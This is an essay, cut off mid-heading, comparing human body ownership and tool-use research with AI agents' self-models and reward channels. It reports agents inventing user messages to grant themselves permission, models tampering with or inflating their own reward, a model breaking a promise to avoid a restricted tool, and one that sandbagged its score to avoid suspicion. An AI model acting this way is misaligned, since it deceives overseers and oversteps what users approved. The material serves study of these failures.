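Edward James Young, a co-founder of Geodesic Research, reported that Claude Code wrote itself messages under a heading for human messages while it monitored training runs unattended. Some of the messages contained instructions to change how it monitored the runs, which it followed. Young and a colleague saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Another user described an agent that asked for permission to save some changes and then wrote the permission itself. When the user objected, the agent replied that the message had looked like the user's, and stopped.

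These are cases of false exclusion. They resemble somatoparaphrenia in that a patient who disowns an arm often attributes it to a particular person. Attribution to the user matters because a user has the authority to give instructions, so an agent that mistakes its own suggestion for the user's can appear to have permission for something that nobody approved. One commenter on Young's report worried that an agent could cheat at a task by inventing a user who allows it, without seeming to disobey.

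The cause is uncertain. Dwyer first blamed the software around the model, which might label the model's reasoning as the user's. But people then reported similar problems with other models and interfaces, often when a conversation neared the maximum length the model could handle. The model itself may instead begin to write the user's side of the conversation. It first learned to predict all kinds of text, including what a person would say next, and it may produce such a prediction as if the person had said it.

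The difference matters for the comparison with people. If the software attaches the wrong label, the model is like a robot that receives false readings from its joints, and it may be reasoning correctly from bad evidence. If the model writes both the label and the message, it has better evidence about who wrote them, because the words came from its own predictions. It still seems to treat them as the user's, perhaps because both the label and the style suggest that the user wrote them. Researchers could tell which had happened from a complete log of what the model produced and what the software added.

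The reports show that the mistake happens, but not how often. Dwyer suspects that people notice it mainly when the agent gives itself permission to do something harmful. Less serious cases may go unreported, while screenshots of the worst ones spread widely.

### What a model takes itself to be

A model could know which words it wrote and still not know what it is. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas et al., 2026) lists several things a model could mean by "I": the current conversation (an instance), the trained parameters (the weights), the character that appears in its replies (a persona), the model together with its tools and memory, the family of successive versions, or all the copies running at once.

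What a model identifies with could affect what it tries to protect. A model that identified with its weights might resist changes to them, while one that identified with its persona might try to get its conversations into the training data of the next version. Douglas and colleagues report that giving a model a different identity can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals.

A companion post, *Models differ in identity propensities*, tests which identities models prefer. The researchers gave each of 15 models a description of what it was, then asked how it would feel about switching to other descriptions. They kept the descriptions similar in length and style. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive).

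| The description offered | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The model is its weights | 0.59 |
| The model is its weights, in different words | 0.58 |
| The model is its character | 0.58 |
| The model has a professional role | −0.02 |
| The model belongs to a research project | −0.81 |
| The model has a list of rules to follow | −0.96 |
| The model is its weights, with contradictions added | −1.72 |

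The wording made almost no difference, but contradictions made a large one, so the models were responding to what the descriptions meant.

In a second experiment, the researchers compared the six identities in 13 models. Models given only a minimal description of themselves as an AI assistant usually preferred to be a character, which was the first choice of 11 models and had an average rating of 4.1 out of 5. But when the researchers assigned one of the six identities, models chose to keep it in 75 to 96% of trials on average. Models assigned the identity of a single conversation rated it highly, even though it was among the least attractive to models given only the minimal description.

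The assigned identity influenced some models more than others, accounting for 15 to 55% of the variation in their ratings. The general appeal of the identity on offer accounted for 22 to 55%. Grok 4.1 strongly preferred to be a character when it had a free choice, but once assigned a different identity, it defended it more strongly than any other model did. GPT-5.2 never chose to remain the collection of all its running copies.

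A follow-up post, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, found that models still generally preferred coherent identities when they never saw the coherent and incoherent versions side by side. In one of the exceptions, a contradictory description of the model as a character did better than a coherent description of it as a collection of copies.

These experiments measure what models say about descriptions of themselves. They do not show that a model would act to protect its weights or persona. The answers may also reflect what companies train their models to say, a problem the companion post acknowledges for similar questions about agency and uncertainty.

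### Whether training text works like a body shape

People have prior expectations about what their bodies look like, which may be why they accept a rubber hand as their own more readily than a wooden stick. A language model has no body to give it such expectations, but it has learned from a great deal of text about people and machines. Douglas and colleagues argue that this text shapes what a model takes itself to be. After ChatGPT became well known, for example, models from other companies sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT. Models also sometimes mention physical actions or personal experiences that would have been impossible for them. In both cases, the model seems to fill a gap in its evidence with whatever its training text makes likely.

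A person expects to have two hands because they have lived with two hands, but most of a model's training text describes other beings. That text could therefore give the model a strong expectation about the wrong kind of self. Douglas and colleagues expect this to change as models learn from more text written by AI systems.

The prior also seems easier to override than the human one. A short description was enough to change which identity most models preferred, whereas one sentence can't persuade a healthy adult that they have no hands. In Ziliotto and colleagues' mirror test, a false sentence about the colour of Claude Sonnet 4.6's body also misled the model, despite the mirror in front of it.

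Style may be a closer equivalent of body shape. It gives a model an expectation of how its own words should look, much as people have for their own hands. Much of this expectation seems to come from later training on replies, since OLMo-3 hardly distinguished its own writing before then. The replies used in the first stage of that training need not have come from the model itself, so it may have learned to recognise its own style from examples that others wrote.

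None of these experiments changed the training text and then measured which words a model counted as its own. Researchers could train two versions of a model on texts that differ only in whether they describe an AI as one conversation or as all its copies. They could then prefill each version's answers with words from another copy. If training text works as a prior, the version trained on the "all its copies" texts should accept those words as its own more readily than the other version.

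## Tools as parts of the body

The body schema is the brain's model of the body's size, shape and position, which it uses to guide movement. In 1911 the neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes suggested that this model can extend to include things that people hold or wear. If so, when someone picks up a rake, their brain briefly treats it as part of their arm, which helps them rake better.

### Monkeys with rakes

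Japanese macaques rarely use tools in the wild, but Atsushi Iriki and colleagues taught some to pull in food with a rake. The researchers then recorded neurons in a part of the parietal cortex where touch and sight converge. Some of these neurons respond both to touch on the monkey's hand and to the sight of something near the hand. *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones* (1996) reports that during raking, the area in which these neurons responded to sight grew to cover the whole rake, or all the space the monkey could now reach.

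Maravita and Iriki report in *Tools for the body (schema)* that training a monkey to use a rake took at least two weeks. After that, five minutes of raking was enough for some neurons with touch areas on the hand to respond to objects anywhere along the rake. Neurons with touch areas around the shoulder and neck, which had responded to objects within reach of the arm, now responded to objects within reach of the rake. Nothing changed if the monkey only held the rake. Raking did not change neurons with touch areas on the fingers, perhaps because a rake extends the arm but cannot pinch. According to *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture*, the expansion faded once the monkey went back to picking up food by hand.

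In another version, the monkeys could see their hands only on a video monitor. After training, the neurons responded to things near the picture of the hand, and after raking they responded along the picture of the rake. When the researchers enlarged the picture of the hand, the area in which the neurons responded grew with it. When they removed everything from the screen except a spot at the tip of the rake, the neurons responded around the spot. The monkeys also pulled back their real hands when a snake or spider approached the hand on the screen. They seemed to be defending the pictured hand, though a monkey might also flinch at a snake anywhere on a screen.

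### Attention, space or a longer arm

A monkey that has just raked in food is likely to watch the far end of the rake, and its neurons may respond more strongly to whatever it is watching. If so, the rake may never have become part of the body schema. Holmes, Spence and colleagues (2008) studied this possibility in humans in *The Multisensory Attentional Consequences of Tool Use*. They scanned volunteers who used a simple tool to feel vibrations, and looked for stronger processing of things seen at the tool's working end. They noted that this result would be consistent with a shift of attention to where the tool is used.

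A shift of attention would also explain part of the monkey result. The effect requires the monkey to use the rake, but a monkey that only holds it has no reason to watch the tip, so this requirement fits a shift of attention as well as a change in the body schema. Attention doesn't so easily explain why neurons for the hand changed while neurons for the fingers stayed the same, or why some neurons responded along the whole shaft when the food was at the tip.

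In *Tool use moves the peri-personal space from the hand to the tip*, Nicholas Holmes also distinguishes three ways a tool could change how sight influences touch. The region around the hand where sight affects touch could extend along the tool, gain a separate patch at the tip, or move from the hand to the tip. To test which occurs, Holmes and colleagues gave people a long tool for each hand, vibrated a thumb or finger, and flashed distracting lights beside the handle, shaft or tip. The paper's title states that the region moves. One would not expect this if the tool simply lengthened the arm, because the space around the hand would then stay sensitive.

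The monkey experiment also does not show whether the body schema changed or only the brain's map of the space close to the body, which researchers call peripersonal space. *Tool-use*, a review, interprets the monkeys' neurons as remapping this space to cover what the rake could reach, although the original researchers described a change in the body schema. The brain could mark more of the room as reachable without changing its estimate of the arm.

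After brain damage, a patient known as P.P. tended to ignore the left side of nearby space, and so marked the middle of nearby lines too far to the right. P.P. marked the middle of distant lines correctly with a laser pointer, but the error returned when P.P. used a long stick at the same distance, as though the brain had remapped far space as near. Maravita and Iriki describe this and several similar cases, but none shows that the patient's brain represented a longer arm.

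In *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema* (2009), Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues tested whether using a tool makes the brain represent the arm as longer. If it does, they reasoned, people should move their bare hand differently after putting the tool down. Participants reached for a block 35 cm away by hand, grasped it repeatedly with a 40 cm mechanical grabber, then reached for it by hand again. The block was always within arm's reach, so participants never had to act in a more distant space.

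After using the grabber, the 14 participants in the first experiment took longer to reach the block, and their hands accelerated less and reached a lower top speed. The way they closed their fingers did not change, as one would expect if only the represented length of the arm had grown. Their movements changed in the same way when they pointed at the block, although they had not practised pointing with the grabber. A second group of 18 gave nearly the same results. A third group of 17 wore a 300 g wrist weight, as heavy as the grabber, and their later movements did not change, so tiredness is an unlikely cause.

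The researchers then blindfolded 12 people, touched them on the elbow, wrist or middle fingertip of the right arm, and asked them to point with the left hand to the spot above each touch. After using the grabber, participants pointed to spots further apart for the elbow and fingertip than they had before. In the reaching experiments, the effects of the grabber lasted for at least the 10 to 15 minutes of testing.

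Michael Arbib, quoted in The Scientist's *Tool use alters brain's map of body*, offered a simpler explanation. Using the grabber changes the angles through which the arm turns, so people may be less confident when they go back to using the hand, "and the less confident you are the slower you go." Lucilla Cardinali replied that participants had used the grabber well from the start, and Angelo Maravita said that they stayed precise and changed only the parameters related to arm size. The result with the weight on the wrist does not rule out Arbib's explanation, because the weight requires no new way of moving. The unchanged grip is better evidence against it, since someone who had lost confidence would probably grasp more cautiously too.

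Arbib also suggested that the participants' pointing might have reflected a change in how they represented space, not in how they represented the arm. That is harder to rule out, and the result comes from only 12 people. But the participants were blindfolded and were touched on the arm, so the more direct explanation is that they represented the arm as longer. This experiment gives better evidence than the other one that a tool can alter the body schema.

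### Feeling through a rod

People also use tools to feel things. A person holding a wooden rod can tell accurately where along its length something taps it, much as they could on their own skin. The rod vibrates differently depending on where the tap lands, and receptors in the hand detect the pattern.

*Somatosensory Cortex Efficiently Processes Touch Located Beyond the Body* describes recordings of the brain's electrical activity during this task. A patient who had lost proprioception but could still feel touch showed responses similar to other people's, which suggests that the vibrations carry the location information. In a second experiment, the brain processed taps on the rod and taps on the arm in similar stages. The researchers concluded that the brain reuses its early processing of touch on the arm to locate touches on the tool.

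By de Vignemont's definition, the rod is embodied in this respect, though few people would say it felt like theirs in the way the arm did.

### Using a tool and owning it

People put down a fork after dinner without feeling that they have lost a hand. Cardinali, Zanini, de Vignemont and colleagues (2021) use this example in *The toolish hand illusion* to distinguish using a tool skilfully from feeling that it is part of the body. They wanted to know whether a tool could also come to feel that way, and whether using it would help.

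Researchers repeated the rubber hand illusion with a 52 cm grabber in place of the rubber hand. The grabber had two rubber prongs and looked little like a hand, but could grasp like one. For two minutes, an experimenter stroked one of the prongs and the participant's hidden index finger, 17 cm away. In the first experiment, 16 people also went through the procedure with a black balloon inflated to the width of the prongs. The later experiments compared synchronous with asynchronous stroking of the grabber.

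| Measure | Grabber, synchronous stroking | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average drift of the felt finger towards the object | 1.2 cm | 0.6 cm towards the balloon |
| People whose finger drifted by more than 0.5 cm | 63% | 37% with the balloon |
| Skin response when a needle stabbed the object | 0.25 microsiemens | 0.04 after asynchronous stroking |

The evidence for a feeling of ownership is weaker than these figures suggest. In the second experiment, 40 people gave higher ratings after synchronous stroking to statements that the grabber felt like their hand and like part of their body, but the average ratings were no higher than neutral. They clearly agreed with only two statements, both about feeling the touch on the grabber. People also agree more readily with statements about touch in the ordinary rubber hand illusion. Synchronous stroking seems mainly to have stopped people from rejecting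 the idea that the grabber was theirs.

Expectation could also have contributed, as it may with a rubber hand. The skin response is hard to interpret because, as the researchers point out, a needle could hurt a hand but would hardly damage a grabber. This may have made the response smaller than a greater threat to the tool would have. It also means that people who responded were reacting as they would to a needle near a hand, not out of concern for the equipment.

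Using the grabber made no clear difference to these effects. Participants in the second experiment picked up a small block with it 48 times, then repeated the illusion. Drift did not reliably change, and in the third experiment, with 32 people, neither did the skin response to the needle. In the 2009 experiments, by contrast, using a grabber changed how people moved. Practice with a tool can therefore alter the model that guides the arm without making the tool feel more like one's own. Matched touch can also produce some signs of ownership in people who have never used the tool.

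Controlling a tool does not guarantee a feeling of owning it. Liesner and Kunde cite an experiment in which people controlled a tool but did not feel that they owned it when it moved in a direction that conflicted with their hand's movement. They also point out that someone moving a pointer on a screen can plan the movement by imagining either the pointer's path or how the hand will feel. The person treats the pointer as the thing that moves only when imagining its path.

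The kind of tool matters as well. Weser, Finotti and colleagues (2017) ran a modified rubber hand experiment that also examined skill and practice, and found that people could feel ownership of one hand tool but not others (*Multisensory integration induces body ownership of a handtool, but not any handtool*). Cardinali's team suggest that an object need not look like a hand if it can do what a hand does, which would explain why the grabber worked better than the balloon. But the two differ in many other ways, so a fairer test would compare a working grabber with one whose prongs are locked shut.

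### Networks that learn from reward

A system can respond to the space around a tool without any idea of owning the tool. In *Egocentric value maps of the near-body environment*, Bufacchi, Somervail and colleagues trained artificial networks to control a simulated limb. An object moved towards the limb, and contact brought a reward or a penalty. The researchers did not build in any special treatment of nearby space.

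The networks learned the value of each action in each situation, written $Q(s,a)$, with a standard rule of reinforcement learning:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $r$ is the reward that follows action $a$ in situation $s$, and $s'$ is the next situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how fast the estimate changes. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

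For example, suppose an object falls one square at a time straight towards the limb, the only available action is to stay still, and contact brings a reward of 1. With $\gamma=0.7$, the value of staying settles at 1 when the object is one step from contact, 0.7 at two steps, 0.49 at three and 0.24 at five. The value falls with distance from the limb, and this pattern moves with the limb because contact happens wherever the limb is. If the limb can also move sideways, objects in neighbouring columns gain value too, since the limb can reach them.

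If the limb has a tool two squares long and is rewarded for contact with the tool's tip, an object five squares from the limb is only three from the tip, so its value roughly doubles, from 0.24 to 0.49. The response of a unit that tracked this value would spread outwards, as responses did in the monkeys. In the simulations, the response expanded only after training with a tool that made it easier to touch the object. This agrees with the finding that a monkey must use the rake, not just hold it, for the response to expand.

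Bufacchi and colleagues compared their networks with data from 21 published experiments by eight research groups. When they trained a network to move two body parts at once, some units responded to objects near the "limb" and others to objects near the "face", as neurons in macaques do. The share of such units rose from 28% to 68% in deeper layers. Networks trained both to catch good objects and to avoid bad ones tended to develop separate groups of units for the two tasks. The researchers could also get the information needed for avoiding by recombining the activity of a network that had learned only to catch.

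Bertoni, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Computational models of peripersonal space representation*, advise caution about such comparisons because neural networks have so many adjustable numbers that they can reproduce known results without working as the brain does. Predictions that experimenters later confirm are better evidence, and a rival model by Elisa Magosso and colleagues has done well by that standard. Their network strengthens the connections between neurons that are active at the same time. To imitate tool use, they activated neurons for touch on the hand together with neurons for distant sights or sounds. The region of nearby space expanded, even though the simulation contained no tool and no reward.

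This model predicted that people would not need a tool either. After experimenters paired touches on the hand with sounds from far away, healthy volunteers responded faster to touch when they heard distant sounds, just as they did after using a tool. The model also predicted that the change would continue after the tool was put down. In one patient with brain damage, distant sights had the same effect after tool use whether or not the patient was holding the tool.

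The reward model could perhaps explain the first result if a touch counts as rewarding in itself, since the sounds would then predict a reward. Testing a tool that touches distant objects but never helps its user would distinguish the two models. The region should expand if matching signals are enough, but not if the expansion depends on reward.

Both models explain the monkeys' neurons without assuming a longer arm or ownership. They do not explain why people in the 2009 experiment moved their bare arms differently. Bufacchi and colleagues' network also received the limb's position as an input from its designers, so it did not have to learn that it had a limb.

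### What an agent might do with its software tools

None of these experiments involved a language model, so they support predictions about language-model agents only by analogy. The three meanings of "part of oneself" introduced at the beginning lead to different predictions about what could go wrong.

If an agent acts through a tool as people act through a limb, it should plan in terms of what the tool can reach and pay little attention to the tool itself. An agent with a customer database might plan to "check the address" without considering that the database could be out of date. Not mentioning the database is weak evidence of this, because people also say "I looked it up" without naming the source, and the model learned from their writing. An experimenter could instead corrupt some of the database's results and measure how soon the agent suspects them. Another copy of the agent would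 receive the same corrupted results in messages from a colleague. If the agent had equal reason to trust both sources but was slower to suspect the database, it would probably be treating the database's results as its own observations.

The monkey experiments suggest that the tool must also be used. Holding the rake did not change the monkeys' neurons, so an agent that has used a tool a hundred times should behave differently from one that only has it on its list. Any change during a task would normally have to come from the text the agent has accumulated. An agent trained by reward to use the tool could have the habit from the start.

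After people put down the grabber, they did not try to pick up blocks beyond their reach. They grasped accurately, and only the speed and timing of their movements still reflected the tool. These results do not really support the prediction that an agent will keep calling a tool after someone removes it. A closer equivalent would be an agent that stops calling the removed tool and finishes the job without it, but still organises its work around the tool's limits. For instance, it might keep splitting a document into ten-page pieces because the removed tool could read only ten pages at a time.

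An agent that calls a tool that has been removed might only be continuing a pattern in its text. To test this, an experimenter could show another copy of the agent the same record of calls, labelled as a different agent's work. If both copies made the mistake equally often, the pattern would explain it. Changing a tool would be more dangerous than removing it, because the agent's old plan would still appear to work. For example, a file command might start overwriting files instead of adding to them.

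The self-model leads to a different prediction, that the agent will confuse the tool's abilities or errors with its own. Suppose the agent gets 60% of a set of calculations right unaided and 98% right with a calculator. The experimenter asks it to predict its unaided score before and after a long session with the calculator. A rise from about 60% to nearly 98% would suggest that it had counted the calculator's ability as its own. The first prediction is needed because an agent that answers 98% after the session might only be overconfident.

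The opposite test would have the calculator start giving wrong answers. An agent that distinguishes the calculator from itself should then trust the calculator less and its own work as much as before, while one that has merged the two should lose confidence in both. The agent's later choices between working alone and using the calculator would be better evidence than its apologies, since a model may have learned to write "I made a mistake" whatever the cause.

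The evidence gives less reason to expect an agent to guard a tool just because it has used the tool a lot. In people, 48 grasps with the grabber did not increase the skin response to a threat. The reward-trained networks suggest another reason an agent might guard a tool. If it has learned to value what the tool brings, it might keep protecting the tool after the tool stops being useful, until further training lowers that value.

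A test of guarding would therefore need a second object, such as a file of correct answers, that had been just as valuable to the agent but that it had never acted through. The experimenter would make both the tool and the file useless, let the agent discover this, and then offer it a small reward for deleting either one. If the agent gave up more reward to keep the tool than to keep the file, usefulness alone could not explain the difference.

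## Reward channels as parts of the agent

A tool is present in only some tasks, but a learning agent gets a score in every task it trains on. The agent may therefore mistake the reward channel, which carries the score, for part of itself more easily than it would any tool.

In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (1998), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give designers the rule that anything an agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. Under this rule, the agent's boundary lies well inside the body. A robot's motors, joints and cameras belong to the environment, because the agent can send a motor a command but cannot guarantee the resulting movement. An animal's muscles and bones also belong to the environment, so a person's own hands are as much outside the agent as a rubber hand is.

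Sutton and Barto also place the reward outside the agent, even when the circuit that computes it is inside the agent's body, because the reward defines the task and an agent that could set its own reward would have no task left. The boundary marks the limit of what the agent can control, so the circuit's output stays outside it even if the agent knows exactly how the circuit works.

The rule and the definition agree only while the agent cannot reach the reward channel. If an agent can write any number into the memory that holds its score, the rule no longer gives a reason to place the score outside the agent, but the definition still does. An agent that had to learn its own boundary would have only the evidence of what happens when it acts.

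### How a score could resemble a limb

Suppose a robot works out its boundary by contingency, checking which signals change when it acts, as a player presses keys to find their character in a game. Across thousands of training tasks, the cups and doors change, but the robot's joints, camera and score are always there. The score depends on what the robot does. No other robot's actions affect it, so it is also private, as Liesner and Kunde think bodily signals must be. A robot that looked for constant, private signals that respond to its actions would find its score along with its joints.

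If the robot counted the reward channel as part of itself, changing the score would be more like scratching an itch than cheating. The robot might also defend the channel, as people defend their hands. On this account, a robot may tamper with its reward because it mistakes the channel for part of itself.

The argument has gaps. A walking robot senses the ground pushing back at every step in every task, and the ground is not part of the robot. The score also follows the robot's actions only loosely. A command to bend a joint nearly always bends it, but the same movement can earn a point in one task and lose one in another. Bahrick and Watson proposed that babies recognise their own legs by the nearly perfect match between what they see and how they move. By that test, a score would resemble a toy or another person more than a leg.

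Many learners also never perceive their score. One standard method for training language models on rewards, REINFORCE, changes the network's parameters $\theta$ after each answer:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, $b$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $\eta$ sets the step size. An above-average reward makes the answer more likely in future. But $r$ affects only the size and direction of the change. It does not appear in the text the model reads, so the model cannot compare its actions with its scores the way a baby can compare its kicks with the swings of a mobile.

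AIXI can make this comparison because its observations include its reward. A language-model agent can too, if the software shows it test results. Without them, a language model knows about its reward channel mainly from documents about how companies train models, much as people know they have a gall bladder because they have been told.

### Heartbeats and electrodes

Two experiments from 2013 suggest that a signal from inside the body can affect where people draw the body's boundary. Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues showed people a virtual hand that pulsed red, either in or out of time with their heartbeat. When the pulses matched, people reported more ownership of the hand, and the felt position of their own hand drifted further towards it. Jane Aspell and colleagues, in *Turning Body and Self Inside Out*, showed people a live video of their own back with a flashing outline. When the flashes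 matched their heartbeat, people identified more strongly with the body in the video and felt that they were closer to it.

A heartbeat is constant and private, like the robot's score. Expectation may also explain less here than in the ordinary rubber hand illusion, since many people cannot easily tell whether a flash matches their heartbeat. But a heartbeat is not a reward, and neither experiment tested whether people come to feel that the source of something they want is part of them. Participants in both experiments came to feel that a picture of a hand or a body was their own, which does not show that the path carrying a signal can become part of the body.

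In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to switch on a weak current. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region deep in the front of the brain, pressed the lever much of the time, but far less once the experimenters turned off the current. In later experiments, some hungry rats kept pressing for current when they could have pressed for food. Researchers often call reward tampering "wireheading" because of these experiments.

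The rat experiments show that an animal may choose direct stimulation over the things that normally reward it. They do not show that the rats mistook the lever or the wire for part of themselves. Olds and Milner did not test this, and a rat can press a lever for food without making that mistake. The experimenters also installed the wire and attached it to a lever, so the rats did not find the reward channel by themselves.

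### An incentive is enough

The main objection to explaining reward tampering as false inclusion is that an agent could have an accurate idea of its own boundary and still tamper, simply because tampering increases its reward. A student who forges an exam certificate likewise knows that the examination board is not part of them.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau developed a mathematical version of the idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a "delusion box", a device that changes what an agent observes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes each of the agent's actions as consisting of something it does to the world and a program $d$ for the box. The world sends back an observation $o_e$, but the agent receives $d(o_e)$. The agent can therefore choose a program that always shows it the maximum reward of 1.

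Let $P$ be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that the box exists. Let $r$ be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists but it does not use it. The values of using and not using the box then satisfy

$$v_{\text{box}}\ge P,\qquad v_{\text{no box}}\le rP+(1-P).$$

The second bound is generous to honest work, because it assumes that the agent would earn a perfect reward in a world without a box. Even so, the agent does better with the box whenever $P>rP+(1-P)$, which rearranges to

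$$P>\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If $r$ is 0.5, the agent should use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. If $r$ is 0.9, the threshold is about 91%. These thresholds are sufficient but not necessary. For example, if honest work yields a reward of 0.5 whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt to use the box yields nothing, a probability above one half is enough. The agent can also explore until it is nearly certain, and will then prefer the box for any $r$ below 1.

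Ring and Orseau argued that agents designed to reach a goal or to predict their observations would use the box too, but that agents designed to gain knowledge would not do so consistently. Hibbard points out that these arguments are not complete proofs. $P$ is the probability that a certain object exists in the world, so an agent gets the same answer whether it regards the box as a foreign machine or as one of its own organs.

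Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a similar result for an agent that makes many decisions in a row. They assume that one action always produces a reward of 1 by changing the measurement, while honest actions earn at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average. Acting honestly once and then tampering at every later step therefore yields at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$ less expected reward than tampering from the start. This loss does not depend on how much the agent values the future, because the agent can collect the full reward at every later step either way. With $r_{\text{task}}=0.2$, each honest action reduces expected reward by at least 0.8. The result follows almost directly from the assumption that tampering always works.

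In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues use diagrams to find incentives for an agent to tamper with its reward. They draw an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. If arrows lead from the agent's action to some setting, and from that setting to the reward, the agent may gain by changing the setting. The diagrams don't include the agent's beliefs about its own boundaries.

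In one example, an agent earns reward by collecting diamonds, but it can also change the setting that determines whether diamonds or rocks count. Suppose it can collect two diamonds or ten rocks, each worth one point if it counts. An agent that maximizes its future score will change the setting and collect the rocks, for ten points instead of two.

Everitt and colleagues address this by making the agent judge all its plans by the present setting. Rocks are then worth nothing even if the setting changes later, so the agent has no reason to change it. But if the agent expects to collect rocks once someone else changes the setting, it now has a reason to stop them. It would give up almost two points to prevent the change. It would do this only to protect its supply of diamonds, though it would look as though it were defending part of itself.

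Hibbard proposes a different remedy: basing an agent's goals on its model of the world rather than directly on what it observes. He gives the example of his own dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. He believed they were resting in the kitchen and cared whether they were happy, and fooling himself with pictures of happy dogs would not have helped them. An agent with goals of this kind has no reason to use the delusion box. Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples rather than a general proof, and the designer still has to specify what counts as a dog in the agent's learned model. Both remedies change how the agent judges outcomes without changing where it draws its boundary.

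A reader's comment on *Physics of RL*, a blog post about how training affects motives, distinguishes agents that treat the grading process as changeable from agents that treat it as fixed. If a health app were rewarded for its user's heart rate, sleep and step count, the first kind of agent might overwrite the score, while the second might force the user to exercise. Either could plan this in advance or learn it by accident. In both cases the grading process can lie outside the agent, so an agent that mistook it for part of itself would be a further possibility, false inclusion.

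### Models that set their own reward

Africa and Ting used REINFORCE to train two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. In two conditions, the model answered and then graded its own answer from 0 to 1. In the first, this grade became the reward. In the second, the grade did not affect the reward, which the software set by comparing the answer with a reference. Models in a control group did not grade themselves. Each run lasted 500 rounds and reused the same 100 examples.

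When Llama's grades set its reward on summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95, but accuracy was only about 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by 0.55 when they did not, so giving the model control of its reward accounts for less than half of the 0.92 gap. On film reviews, the gap was about 0.20 when the grades set the reward and near zero or negative when they did not.

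The gap for summaries is hard to interpret, because Africa and Ting measured accuracy with ROUGE, which counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary that uses different words can score low, so a model that gives itself 0.7 may not be overconfident. This problem does not affect the comparison between the two conditions in which the models graded themselves.

Tampering did not always replace the task. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

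These results show that training can produce tampering when a model can write to its reward channel, but they give little evidence about why it tampers. REINFORCE makes any high grade more likely, even if the model does not represent the grade as affecting anything. The models could also write any number, so by Sutton and Barto's rule the experimenters had effectively placed the reward inside the agent. Under that rule, the tampering did not reflect an error about the agent's boundary.

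*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) reports a toy experiment with a less direct incentive. Qwen3.5-2B answered 2,400 questions, mostly about itself, and rated each answer from 0 to 9. The rating rewarded only the answer, not the act of rating, so the model could raise its reward only by learning to write answers it would rate highly.

Sixty training runs from the same starting model produced very different results. Some models claimed human-like feelings, and one became a "Party loyalist". Another learned to influence the grader by ending its answers with a declaration that they deserved "a full Band 10/10". The model and its grader were the same network, but the experiment did not test whether the model regarded the two as one thing. The models' descriptions of themselves also changed in training, from Qwen to names that included Llama-3 and the "Guardian Angel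 of China". These descriptions can hardly settle whether a model saw the grader as part of itself, since many of the trained models answered "yes" to almost anything.

### Models that aim to please the grader

An agent that pursues a high score and one that tries to do the task well behave the same way as long as the grader rewards good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two aims by changing what models believed about their graders. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

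Researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research trained two copies of each model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers used training instead of putting these claims in the prompt because a capable model might recognise prompted claims as a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

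They then gave the models a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish without it. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from two stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which each model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
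|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar but less uniform trend in 14 coding tests, where the documents concerned harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The effect grew when the documents set the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, but changed little when the documents set users against the leadership. The later models had therefore not simply become more obedient to any authority in the documents.

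Training models to cheat also increased the effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after other researchers had trained the model to cheat on tests. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points after similar training.

The finding may not apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 during a course on AI safety and found no such effect. Olmo is a good subject because its developers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. But this result does not show which models the effect applies to, because Olmo may have had too little of that training, or too narrow a range of tasks, for the habit to develop, and a student project is easier to get wrong than a large one.

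Some models write about their graders without prompting. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In their own tests, one version of o3 gave an even number to a user who had asked for an odd one, because text attached to the request said that the grader rewarded even numbers.

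In these examples, the models seem to treat the grader as another party that they can satisfy or deceive. This fits the incentive explanation better than false inclusion, but the evidence is not decisive, because people also act on beliefs about their own bodies. Someone who reads that their stomach cannot tolerate milk will stop drinking it without thinking the stomach is somebody else's. Højmark and colleagues' documents changed the models' beliefs about what the grader would reward, which does not settle whether a model might count the grader as part of itself.

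### How training spreads a habit

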